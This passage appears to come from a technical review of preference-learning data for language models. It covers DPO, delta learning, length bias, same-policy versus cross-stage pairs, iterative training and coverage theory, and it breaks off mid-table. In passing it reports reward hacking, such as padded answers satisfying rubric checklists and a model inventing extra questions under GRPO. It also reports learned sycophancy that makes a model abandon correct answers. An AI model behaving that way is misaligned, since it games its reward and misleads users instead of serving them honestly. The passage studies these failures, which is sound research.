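Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without having a judge compare them. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from training on Tülu 3's own judged data. GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs matched the rule "the larger model wins" 80.5% of the time. Training on those labels gave an average of 62.9, so changing the other fifth of the labels made no clear difference.

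The same paper has the clearest demonstration of how much DPO can amplify a stylistic difference. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer. After Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to about one. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers reduced it to 4.4, because that method copies the chosen answers instead of learning from the difference. DPO extrapolated well beyond its data, and it would do so just as readily whether or not the difference was useful.

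Geng and colleagues use a simple mathematical setting to explain why the skills come through. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct direction. Training on the pairs moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. Part of that difference points towards the correct direction, because the chosen teacher is more accurate, and the rest reflects the teachers' particular errors. With so many dimensions, those errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's own, so they rarely make its mistakes worse, provided that training doesn't go on too long.

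This argument is less reassuring for training stages, because the student is often the later stage itself and shares all its errors. As an illustration, we can put this case into their condition for improvement. Write a_E and a_L for the cosines of the angles that the earlier and later stages make with the correct direction, and s for the cosine of the angle between the two stages. Training the later stage to prefer its own answers over the earlier stage's then helps only if

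s · a_L > a_E

Suppose a round of training raises accuracy from 79.5% to 82.3%, which corresponds to a_E = 0.80 and a_L = 0.85. Further training in the same direction helps if the round turned the model by less than about 20 degrees, and otherwise hurts. So even though the later stage is better, further training makes the model worse if most of what changed was unrelated to accuracy. Language models are far more complicated, but the condition shows why improvement and optimisation shift need separate measurements.

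The closest experiment to this case gave a small positive result. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of Llama 3.2 3B, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2. The chosen answers came from the model being trained, as in this case, but the rejected ones came from a smaller related model rather than an earlier checkpoint.

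Strong–weak pairs also seem to work for reasoning. *Decomposing the Delta* compared pairs from two weak models, with s1-7B's answers chosen and s1-3B's rejected, against pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 whose final answers a program had checked. DPO on either set improved Nemotron-8B by a similar amount on maths. Taking the chosen answers from stronger models, with s1-3B's still rejected, added little in maths but brought steady gains in science and coding.

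An AI judge also compared the chosen and rejected reasoning in each of these datasets. It rated how well each step followed from the last on a five-point scale, and the chosen reasoning scored 0.96 points higher when it came from s1-7B and about 2 points higher when it came from the strongest models. The judge's ratings therefore suggest that some of the difference between the sources was real quality. *Olmo 3* applied delta learning at a larger scale.

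In Geng and colleagues' experiments, however, training a student to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 72B over those from the 32B or 14B version made the student worse, even though the 72B model was stronger. They suspect that both answers in these pairs were much better than the student's own, and that training against the rejected ones made good answers less likely.

Their main result is harder to reconcile with the near-zero gains in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Both papers assign labels by model size and compare the results with those from judged data. They differ in source models, prompts, training settings, benchmarks and usually student size. No experiment here isolates which of these differences matters. Geng and colleagues also matched the results from judged data when they trained OLMo 2 7B, so the student's model family probably doesn't explain the discrepancy.

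A model can improve on benchmarks and still pick up bad habits from its preference data. The Olmo 3 pairs were part of a successful recipe, but they also made the model more likely to abandon correct answers. A benchmark average would not reveal this unless one of the benchmarks tested for it.

### Checks for a data owner

A developer who knows which stage produced each answer can check for the problem before training a large model. The simplest check is to predict the labels from the stages alone. For each combination of stages, the developer finds which one usually wins in part of the data, then predicts that it wins every time in the rest. If the later stage wins 75% of cross-stage comparisons, this rule is 75% accurate without using the text of the answers. A reward model that reaches 76% on the same pairs may have learned little more than how to recognise the later stage.

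If the labels can be predicted with high accuracy from the answers' sources alone, cross-stage accuracy is poor evidence that the reward model can judge an answer. The developer should therefore also test it on pairs whose answers come from the same stage, where recognising the stage doesn't help. High accuracy from sources alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because the later stage's answers may in fact be better.

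Suppose the reward model scores 76% on pairs from different stages and 54% on pairs from the same stage. Some drop is normal, because people disagree more about two samples from one policy, as OpenAI's researchers did in the summarisation project. The model's accuracy on each kind of pair should therefore be compared with how often annotators agree on that kind. If annotators agree on 65% of the same-stage pairs and the reward model scores 54%, it is missing distinctions that people can make.

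For a specific feature such as length, the developer can fit a small model to the labels:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = c · (stage lead) + a · (length lead)

The stage lead is +1 if the first answer comes from the later stage, −1 if from the earlier one, and 0 if both answers come from the same stage. If a falls close to zero once c is in the model, length was mostly a proxy for the stage. If a hardly changes, annotators responded to length or to something that accompanies it within each stage, such as useful detail. The developer should repeat the analysis for each kind of prompt, since opposite patterns in maths and code can cancel out when the data are pooled.

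A classifier trained only on formatting can pick up differences that no one thought to list. If it separates later answers from earlier ones almost perfectly, a reward model could also tell the two stages apart by style. But this check would have missed the sycophancy in the Olmo 3 data, because that habit wasn't visible in the answers. To find such habits, the developer has to test the source models themselves, for example by asking both checkpoints the same questions and objecting to their correct answers.

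The strongest check uses the label swap. The developer trains one small model on the cross-stage pairs with the later stage's response always labeled the winner, and another with the earlier stage's response always labeled the winner. If a habit becomes more common in one model and less common in the other, a model can learn it from which stage wrote the response, without any human judgment. A third model, trained on the annotators' real labels, then shows how many of those habits their choices pass on.

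## What changes when both answers come from the same policy?

If both answers in a pair are sampled independently from one policy, the label can't reflect a difference between training stages, because both answers came from the same stage. Annotators can still favour the longer answer, though, and the two answers are often so alike that the choice is close to a guess.

### What symmetry rules out

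Suppose 80% of a policy's answers to some prompt contain a list. Each of two samples then has an 80% chance of containing one, so the gap p − q in the previous section's formula is zero. The gap is also zero for every other feature, including ones nobody has thought to measure. This holds for each prompt separately, so the average isn't zero merely because opposite gaps in maths and code cancel out.

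When both answers come from the same policy, a correlation between length and preference has fewer possible explanations. Suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and their scores are independent of length among the policy's answers to a prompt. The longer of two answers is then as likely to lead by 0.5 as to trail by 0.5, and because σ(0.5) + σ(−0.5) = 1, it wins half the time on average. If it wins more often, the scores must depend on length, either because the annotators like length or because this policy's longer answers tend to be better.

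Even when both answers come from the same policy, the reward model that labels them can still be biased. It may have learned from older pairs, whose answers came from different training stages, that answers with lists tend to win. It will then favour the answer with a list, and its labels will reintroduce the old confounding.

### Length still gets into the labels

Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and a developer samples two answers from the same model. The first explains in 45 words how to freeze the wax, scrape it off and iron out the rest through paper. The second gives the same steps in 110 words because it also restates the question and wishes the user luck. An annotator who takes length as a sign of care picks the second, so training on that label rewards padding.

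In the worked example from the section on amplification, lengths had a standard deviation of 80 tokens, and an answer 100 tokens longer than an equally good one won 60% of comparisons. Two samples from that policy differ by 90 tokens on average, and the longer one wins about 59% of the time. That rate is within the range of the broad human-labelled datasets, and here it comes entirely from annotators' taste for longer answers. The amplification formula also applies in full, because it needs only the variation in length within one policy.

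Developers often sample five answers and let a reward model pick the best and the worst, which widens the length gap. If reward and length are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the chosen answer is on average 2.33ρ standard deviations longer than the rejected one, compared with 1.13ρ when only two answers are sampled. At the correlation of 0.1 that Fein and colleagues found in recent reward models, the gap is 19 tokens instead of 9. For the old WebGPT reward model, which had a correlation of 0.72, it is 134 tokens instead of 65.

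### Comparing three kinds of pair

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, compared same-source pairs with two alternatives, using 60,000 prompts and a reward model called ArmoRM.

- **Same-source pairs:** one model gives five answers, and ArmoRM picks the best and the worst. The model can be the policy itself or another one.
- **Different-source pairs:** two models give one answer each, usually Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and ArmoRM picks the winner.
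- **Fixed-source pairs:** the answers are the same as in the different-source pairs, but the stronger model's answer is always the chosen one.

They describe each pair by its distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = ( σ(r_Δ) − 0.5 ) / ( e_Δ + p_Δ + 1 )

Here r_Δ is how far ArmoRM scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The edit distance e_Δ is the number of tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and p_Δ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference policy gives them. A high DCRM means that improvement makes up a large part of the total difference between the answers.

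With Llama 2 7B as the policy, its own pairs had an average edit distance of 427 and a log-probability difference of 32, compared with 542 and 226 for different-source pairs. The reward margin was 0.028 for the policy's own pairs, 0.020 for different-source pairs and 0.010 for fixed-source pairs. The fixed-source margin is low because ArmoRM preferred Mistral's answer in about 30% of the pairs, and the fixed label contradicts that preference. Average DCRM, on the paper's scale, was 4.54 for the policy's own pairs, 1.13 for different-source pairs and 0.43 for fixed-source pairs.

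Huang and Goyal then trained three small models with DPO. The table gives the models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, which estimate how often a judge would prefer a model's answers to GPT-4's if both were equally long.

| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Same source: the policy itself | 22.4% | 22.8% | 27.0% |
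| Same source: Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 19.4% | 23.0% |
| Same source: Gemma 2 9B | 15.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| Same source: Llama 3 8B | 19.6% | 27.8% | 25.5% |
| Different sources, one answer each | 14.1% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| Different sources, largest margin among five answers each | 16.2% | 21.7% | 24.4% |
| Fixed source | 13.3% | 17.8% | 16.8% |

(For Gemma 2B, the two sources in the last three rows are Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The paper's main table gives 10.3% for Llama 3.2 on fixed-source pairs, but its appendix gives 17.8% and assigns 10.3% to another pair of models.)

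The clearest result comes from fixed-source labels, which depend on which model wrote each answer. Switching to these labels, with the answers unchanged, lowered scores by one to six points. In a pilot study, Llama 2's answers became shorter and filled up with emojis after fixed-source training. Gemma's answers used more emojis than Mistral's. We would expect both changes when the labels depend on the source.

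The advantage of a shared source is less certain. The same-source pairs had the benefit of being selected from five answers, while the different-source pairs used one draw from each model. When the different-source pairs were selected in the same way, they did about as well as same-source pairs from either model. The policy's own pairs still did better, but that could be because they suit the policy rather than because both answers share a source.

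Across the training sets, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM raised the different-source results to 16.8%, 24.5% and 26.1%. For Llama 3.2, the result was better than training on its own pairs chosen by margin alone, so careful selection can offset some of the loss from mixing sources.

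Neither training a model on its own pairs nor selecting those pairs by DCRM reliably keeps answers short. After one round of training on its own pairs, Llama 3.2's average answer grew from 1,980 characters to 2,725, while Llama 2's barely changed (1,502 to 1,530). Selecting by DCRM made Llama 3.2's answers slightly longer, at 2,825 characters, even though its edit-distance term penalizes differences in length between the two answers.

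### Closer answers, noisier labels

Samples from one policy tend to resemble each other. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a sentence-embedding model to measure the similarity between chosen and rejected answers. The similarity averaged 0.86 for pairs generated by a Mistral model and 0.64 for pairs from UltraFeedback's pool of models.

A preference for length affects labels more when two answers are close in quality. Suppose the shorter answer is better, but annotators value the other one's extra length at 0.405. They pick the better answer 64% of the time if its quality lead is 1.0, but only 45% of the time if the lead is 0.2. *AudioJudge* reports this pattern for spoken answers, where the judges' preference for length mainly affected pairs of similar quality. Same-policy pairs can therefore remove the effect of the training stage and still increase the influence of length on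 the labels.

Random labelling errors are less harmful than errors that depend on length. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the implicit reward gap that DPO learns for a pair as log( q / (1 − q) ), where q is the share of labels, errors included, that favour the first answer. If careful annotators would pick that answer 75% of the time, the gap should be 1.10. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random lowers q to 65% and the gap to 0.62, so DPO still favours the same answer, but less strongly. But if the two answers are equally good and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time, DPO learns a gap of 0.405 when the correct gap is 0.

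Chang, Sun and colleagues point out in *GapPO* that standard methods give a pair of answers rated 4.8 and 1.2 no more weight than a pair with a negligible difference. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tries to sort labels into correct, flipped and tied ones during training, because DPO otherwise updates the policy directly toward the answer labeled as better, even when the two are tied.

Picking the two most similar answers removes useful differences along with the noise. When Huang and Goyal ignored the reward margin and chose Llama 2's pairs only for small distances, its win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for pairs chosen by full DCRM. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) also found that differences between answers can help. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, they steered a model's answers with short instructions about style and content. Sampling the two answers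 under different instructions instead of the same one raised the win rate from 10.8% to 12.3%.

Same-policy pairs also contain no information about answers that the policy never gives. If its answers to a question all run from 250 to 400 tokens, the labels can't show that 60 would have been enough. If every sample contains the same factual error, so does every chosen answer. This matters for DPO because Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers affects the result most, and a chosen answer in a same-policy pair can be no better than the policy's best sample.

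One remedy is to add an answer from another model. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate five samples from the policy and an answer of its own. Leaving out the GPT-4o answers lowered the length-controlled win rate by at least six points. GPT-4o also judged the final evaluation, so some of that loss may reflect a bias toward answers that resemble its own. Adding GPT-4o's answers also removes the symmetry between answers from the same policy, because features typical of its answers can then predict the label.

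### When each policy supplies the next pairs

In iterative DPO, developers sample pairs of answers from the current policy, have a judge label them, train the policy on the labeled pairs, and repeat with the updated policy. Both answers in a pair come from the same distribution in every round, but any bias in the judge also affects the labels in every round.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent the lean from accumulating if developers also replace the reference policy with the latest checkpoint, as is common. The penalty then limits movement within a round but not the total distance from the original model. If each round reaches its optimum under the same reward r, the policy after T rounds is

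π_T ∝ π_0 · exp( T · r / β )

Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore produce the same policy as a single round at β of about 0.033. In the normal model of length, each round adds the same number of tokens.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) saw much faster growth in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged 1,376 characters. The first round of training used other models' answers and raised the average to about 2,060. The next two rounds used pairs of answers from the latest checkpoint, labelled by a reward model, and raised it to about 5,600. Both answers in each of these pairs came from the same stage of training, so the stage can't have predicted the labels. The growth in those two rounds must have another cause, such as the reward model's bias toward longer answers or DPO's own sensitivity to length.

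Some of the extra text was padding, and some was false. In one verbose answer about why the moon is visible in daytime, the model wrote that the moon is always in the sky during the day. The final model won 57.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4, but only 45.5% after the length correction. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, it scored 18.1%, compared with 22.1% for ordinary DPO. Adding a length penalty from the second round on kept answers at about 2,000 characters.

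Later measurements vary a good deal:

| Experiment | Rounds | Average length before, in characters | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, OpenChat 7B | 3 | 1,376 | about 5,600 |
| Kim and colleagues, Mistral 7B, separate reward model as judge | 4 | 1,409 | 1,709 |
| Kim and colleagues, Mistral 7B, implicit reward as judge | 4 | 1,409 | 2,412 |
| Tsai and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o answers | 3 | 2,237 | 3,786 |
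| Tsai and colleagues, Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o answers | 3 | 1,375 | 7,506 |

Both runs by Kim and colleagues started after a first round of DPO on existing data, which had already lengthened answers from 901 characters to 1,409. Answers then grew by 71% in the run that labeled pairs with the model's own implicit reward, and by 21% in the run that used a separate reward model. The runs also used different β values, but these don't explain the gap, because a smaller β should produce more growth under the formula, and the run with less growth had the smaller β. The choice of reward for labeling pairs probably explains much of the difference.

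Growth also varies from round to round. In the experiments by Tsai and colleagues, Llama's answers grew by an average of 1,044 characters in the first round, 345 in the second and 160 in the third, while Mistral's grew by 1,049, 2,941 and 2,141. Llama's average of 3,786 characters after three rounds partly reflects a few extreme cases, as the median was 2,796. A second run of the full procedure in a different configuration ended at an average of 5,324 characters, so any single figure for growth is rough.

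In both GPT-4o-labelled runs, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose in every round, so these figures don't show that the models' responses only got longer. But more rounds don't always help. In *TPMM-DPO*, a method for merging models between rounds (2026), the ordinary iterative DPO baseline's score rose to 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. Using an average of earlier models as the reference avoided the fall, which fits the idea that constantly replacing the reference lets a policy drift too far.

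Features other than length also drift. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o which quality, such as clarity or vividness, stood out most in each answer. In ordinary iterative training, the mix of these qualities moved steadily away from that of the initial DPO model. The trained models' implicit rewards also agreed less with human judgments of honesty and harmlessness.

Fully online training can also make answers longer. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model for corporate use whose answers grew from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens under DPO. Switching to GRPO with only a reward model's score made the problem worse, as the model began to generate extra questions and answer them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a checklist replaced preference labels, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the items that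 required something to be present, but had no advantage on items that required something to be absent.

### Pooling pairs from several rounds

Suppose a developer keeps 10,000 pairs from each of three rounds and trains on all of them. The older pairs are now off-policy, but each still contains two answers from a single checkpoint, so none are cross-stage pairs and the gap p − q is zero in every round and in the pool. Answers in the third round may be twice as long as those in the first, but no pair contains one of each.

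Cross-stage pairs appear if the developer instead pools the answers and ranks everything the three checkpoints wrote for the same prompt. Tsai and colleagues avoided this by giving each round its own prompts. They mixed in up to 30% of the previous round's pairs with their original labels, so a policy's sample was never compared with a sample from another round.

When every comparison is between two answers from the same round, the pooled data can't directly show whether the third round's answers are better than the first's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, you could add any constant to the scores of all third-round answers without changing the predicted probability of any label. A reward model will still score all the answers on one scale, but it does so by extrapolating from features that the rounds share. If longer answers won within every round, it may score the third round's answers highest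 because they are longer, even though nobody has compared them with the first round's.

Comparing answers across training rounds would fill this gap and bring back short answers that the current policy no longer gives. An annotator who sees a 100-token answer from the first checkpoint beside a 300-token answer from the third can indicate that training has gone too far. No pair of 300-token answers could show this. But the training stage can again predict the label, so the developer needs to record which checkpoint wrote each answer and keep enough same-stage pairs to separate the effect of length from that of training stage.

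## Do pairs from the current policy train a better model?

When both responses in a pair come from the same policy, differences in training stage can't affect the label. Pairs from the current policy also train a better model in most controlled comparisons, provided the developer keeps sampling new ones as the policy changes. The advantage is weaker on open-ended requests, and it can reverse for a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning. Some of the published gains also shrink considerably once the judge corrects for length.

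### What coverage means

Most theoretical explanations rely on coverage, meaning how well the answers in a dataset represent the answers that the policy being learned would give. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure it as the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy of interest to its probability under the policy that supplied the data, which they assume is the reference policy. If the policy of interest gives an answer 20% of the time and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, the ratio is 20, and the data contain few examples of an answer that users will often see.

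Global coverage requires a single limit on this ratio for every possible policy, prompt and answer:

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

For each possible answer, "every possible policy" includes one that always gives that answer. The reference must therefore give every answer with probability at least 1/C, so C must be at least the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 ten-token answers. A language model gives each of them a nonzero probability, so the condition can hold, but only with a C so large that a guarantee based on it is useless.

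Local coverage requires the limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. This condition is weaker because it does not apply to policies that a well-controlled training run would never reach.

Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, while online RLHF needs only local coverage. Both DPO and online RLHF fall short of the best achievable objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) by at most an amount proportional to C times the square root of the reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. C is the global coverage constant for DPO and the local one for online RLHF, and the local constant is never larger and can be far smaller.

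DPO can shift probability to answers that nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a very long answer. The reference policy gives the short and medium answers half the time each and never gives the long one. Annotators have never judged the long answer and like the other two equally, so the right policy is the reference itself. If DPO mistakenly lowers the implicit reward of the short and medium answers by 0.1 each, its loss doesn't change, because the loss depends only on the gap between those two rewards. But at β = 0.1, the error multiplies both probabilities by e^(−1), or about 0.37. The short and medium answers fall to 18% each, and the other 63% goes to the long answer.

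Real models spread the lost probability over many answers, but the long answers that Park and colleagues saw after DPO would fit this kind of shift in probability.

Online RLHF avoids the leak because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. Once the policy starts to give the long answer, training samples that answer and penalises it. The proof assumes that the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, in which case the KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20. Assuming bounded scores is reasonable because developers often clip or normalise rewards. The theorem also assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a policy that fully optimises the objective.

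Local coverage can still be poor, though. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy can stay close to the reference in KL divergence and still give some answers vastly more often than the reference does. At a divergence of 1, the policy could give an answer 1% of the time and up to about e^100 times as often as the reference does. They therefore have to assume that the local coverage constant is reasonably small.

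### Fresh samples without fresh labels

In this theory, online RLHF uses the same fixed pairs as DPO, and no annotator labels the new samples. So the theorem supports sampling from the policy during training, but it doesn't directly support collecting new human comparisons.

Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which runs DPO on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled samples from the current policy. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the model's KL divergence from 69 to 49. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the win rates were not adjusted for length, but a limit of 53 tokens per summary left little room for padding.

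They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. The plain win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 25.3% to 30.9% with DPO and to 32.2% with HyPO. The length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. Controlling for length reduced DPO's gain from 5.6 points to 2.4 but increased HyPO's lead over DPO from 1.3 points to 2.3.

### Can DPO learn an answer that isn't in its data?

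Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO update leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer can't appear in the preference data. This can't hold exactly for a real language model, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all its answers, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of similar ones.

Song and colleagues give an example in which sharing helps. There are again three answers, each starting at 33%, and the medium one lies halfway between the others in the features the model uses. The data contain only the short and medium answers, and annotators prefer the medium one. Training increases the weight on whatever distinguishes medium from short. If this makes the medium answer e times as likely as the short one, it also makes the long answer e times as likely as the medium one. The short, medium and long answers then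 have probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The medium answer has become less likely even though annotators preferred it, and most of the probability has moved to the long answer, which wasn't in the data.

DPO has generalised well if the long answer is the best, but if annotators would have found it tiresome, DPO has turned a sensible preference for medium over short answers into verbosity. The data look the same in both cases, but annotators could distinguish them by judging a sample from the updated policy.

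### Why coverage can improve with each batch

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, follow how it changes during iterative DPO. (They are a different group from Kim, Yoon and colleagues, who steered answers with short instructions.)

They describe each answer by a list of features φ, and each policy by a list of weights θ:

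π(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp( θ · φ(x, y) )

Here π_0 is the starting policy, and the goal of training is to find the weights of the target policy, which is the exact RLHF solution given earlier. Coverage is measured by how much the sampled answers vary in the features that vary under the target. If every answer in a batch contains a list, for example, the labels can't show how much annotators like lists.

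Let r be the distance between the current weights and the target weights, and let C(r) be the worst coverage constant at that distance. Leaving out factors that stay the same from round to round, their error bound for a batch of n pairs is

r_next² ∝ C(r) / n

A policy closer to the target covers it better, so C(r) falls. The next batch then produces a smaller error, even though it contains no more pairs. An offline learner never gets this benefit, because all its pairs come from the starting distance R.

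Iterative DPO can need far fewer pairs in total than an offline learner. To get within a distance ε of the target, an offline learner needs about C(R)/ε² pairs in the worst case, while iterative DPO needs about R²/ε² or C(R) · ln(R/ε), whichever is larger. If C(R) is 1,000 and R is 4, reaching ε = 0.1 takes 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,700 with iterative DPO. For ε = 0.05, the counts are 400,000 and 6,400. The formulas omit constants that could be large, so these counts are useful mainly for showing how the number of pairs grows as ε shrinks.

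The theorem assumes that the chosen features can express the target, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reference remains the starting policy in every round. Each batch must also be at least roughly as large as C(R), so a starting policy with very poor coverage requires a lot of data either way. The annotator must have the preferences that the developer wants. If the annotator favours length, iterative DPO converges quickly to a policy that is too verbose.

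Kim and colleagues also tested iterative DPO on Reddit summaries with a small Pythia model. They compared it with an offline run that made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Both runs started with the same kind of on-policy data, but only the iterative run received new data as the policy changed. The iterative run kept improving, while the offline run levelled off early and then got slightly worse. GPT-5 mini judged the summaries, with no stated correction for length. The iterative run also used five times as many labelled pairs, so this experiment doesn't show which method is better for a fixed labelling budget.

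Their chat experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct. Length-controlled win rates after each of three rounds of on-policy DPO were 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three passes of off-policy DPO, so on-policy training took two rounds to overtake off-policy training. The off-policy model scored slightly higher on two of six other benchmarks, TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5) and ARC, a set of science questions (65.6 against 64.5).

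### The founding comparison

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a careful early test of whether fresh samples from the current policy help. They used four sets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena.

For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to predict which of two answers would be preferred. This model replaced the human annotators, relabelling the data and later judging the results. They then trained 770-million-parameter policies on the relabelled data in two ways. Offline training used the pairs directly. Online training first fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label fresh samples from the policy. Online training therefore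 had no more information about the judge's preferences than offline training did.

Both methods minimised the IPO loss. IPO resembles DPO, but it trains the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of always rewarding a larger gap. Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model, so that a method couldn't look better just by moving the policy further from that model.

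Online training generally won more often than offline training at the same KL divergence, and it reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for Arena and harmlessness. The comparison used one group of settings for online training but pooled results from many settings for offline training, which should have favoured offline training. Both methods eventually made the policy worse through over-optimisation.

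The judge had no length correction. It was trained on human comparisons, including Anthropic's helpfulness data, where longer answers tend to win. The model that guided online training was then trained on the judge's labels. Online training could therefore have done better partly by finding longer answers more efficiently.

### Reusing the online data

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better only because its data includes more varied answers. They saved every labelled pair from an online run. Training a new policy on those pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because each update is the same. When they shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline, the policy did hardly any better than with the original offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. A little shuffling did no harm, so pairs from a slightly old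 checkpoint are probably fine.

Better answers didn't help much either. Tang and colleagues sampled both answers in each pair from the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and had the 11-billion-parameter judge label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly.

Pairs worked better when their answers were closer to the starting policy's. Pairs with one answer from the SFT model and one from step 800 of online training worked about as well as the original data, whose answers resemble the SFT model's. Pairs with answers from steps 800 and 4,000 worked much less well. Both sets pair answers from different stages, so pairing across stages doesn't by itself make data useless for training. At least one answer should resemble what the policy currently writes.

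Offline training made the policies better at ranking pairs. They ranked 60–70% of the original pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but still wrote better answers. One likely reason that better ranking didn't lead to better answers is that these losses use log-ratios. Halving the probability of a rejected answer lowers its log-ratio by 0.69, whether the probability goes from 20% to 10% or from 0.002% to 0.001%. The first change frees a tenth of the policy's outputs for better answers, but the second has almost no effect that a user would see. With off-policy pairs, training can reduce the loss through many changes like the second.

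### Does the shuffled data contradict the coverage theory?

The shuffled dataset's failure isn't evidence against Song and colleagues' theorem about coverage, even though the dataset contained every answer that the online run had used. They prove that offline methods need global coverage, and adding one training run's answers to a dataset falls far short of that. Their argument for online methods also depends on controlling the policy on its own current samples, which the shuffled run couldn't do because most of its pairs came from other points in training.

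The result is harder to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' account. A loss summed over pairs has the same minimum whatever order the pairs come in. The shuffled data included late batches, which should cover the target well, so a policy that reached the minimum should have benefited from them. But the policies were neural networks trained for a limited number of steps, and they may never have come near the minimum.

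Tang and colleagues' other experiments support this explanation. When they replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, shuffled data matched online training at the KL divergences the runs reached. With IPO, the gap between shuffled and online data shrank on two of three tasks as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, while the gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank more slowly. Coverage therefore seems to matter, but a small policy trained on contrastive pairs also needs them in a suitable order.

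Fresh sampling also matters less when the data already contain the best answers. According to Tang and colleagues' summary, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that online training has no clear advantage when the reward peaks within the offline data. The paper also studied losses that lower the probability of rejected answers. Song and colleagues interpret it as showing that these losses and fresh sampling have separate benefits, and that combining them works best. Tang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is consistent with the benefits being separate, since online training kept its lead on two of the three datasets even when nothing pushed down the probability of rejected answers.

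### Maths and code against open-ended requests

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, point out that Tajwar and colleagues' controlled setting differs from real training, and they criticise other comparisons for changing the algorithm along with the data. In their own experiments, they used DPO throughout and changed only the source of the pairs. The off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback's pool of models. The on-policy answers came from the starting model, with a reward model picking the best and worst. They sampled these on-policy answers before training, so they tested pairs from the starting policy rather than new pairs sampled as the policy changed.

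For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on-policy pairs gave a length-controlled win rate 5.7 points higher than off-policy pairs on maths and 7.0 points higher on coding. They gave win rates 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. The maths and coding gains didn't grow with answer length, so longer answers are unlikely to explain them.

The evidence for this pattern is weak. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each category is small, and with 100 prompts, chance alone would often move a win rate by four points. Even for maths, the win rate measures a judge's preference rather than the share of correct answers. The pattern is still plausible, since a model can sample several solutions to a maths problem and learn from the one that works, while a request for a story may benefit from ideas the model would never produce.

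Across all prompts, neither source was clearly better, but a half-and-half mixture of the two with the same total number of pairs beat both. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | Tülu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 8.5% | 24.4% | 8.5% |
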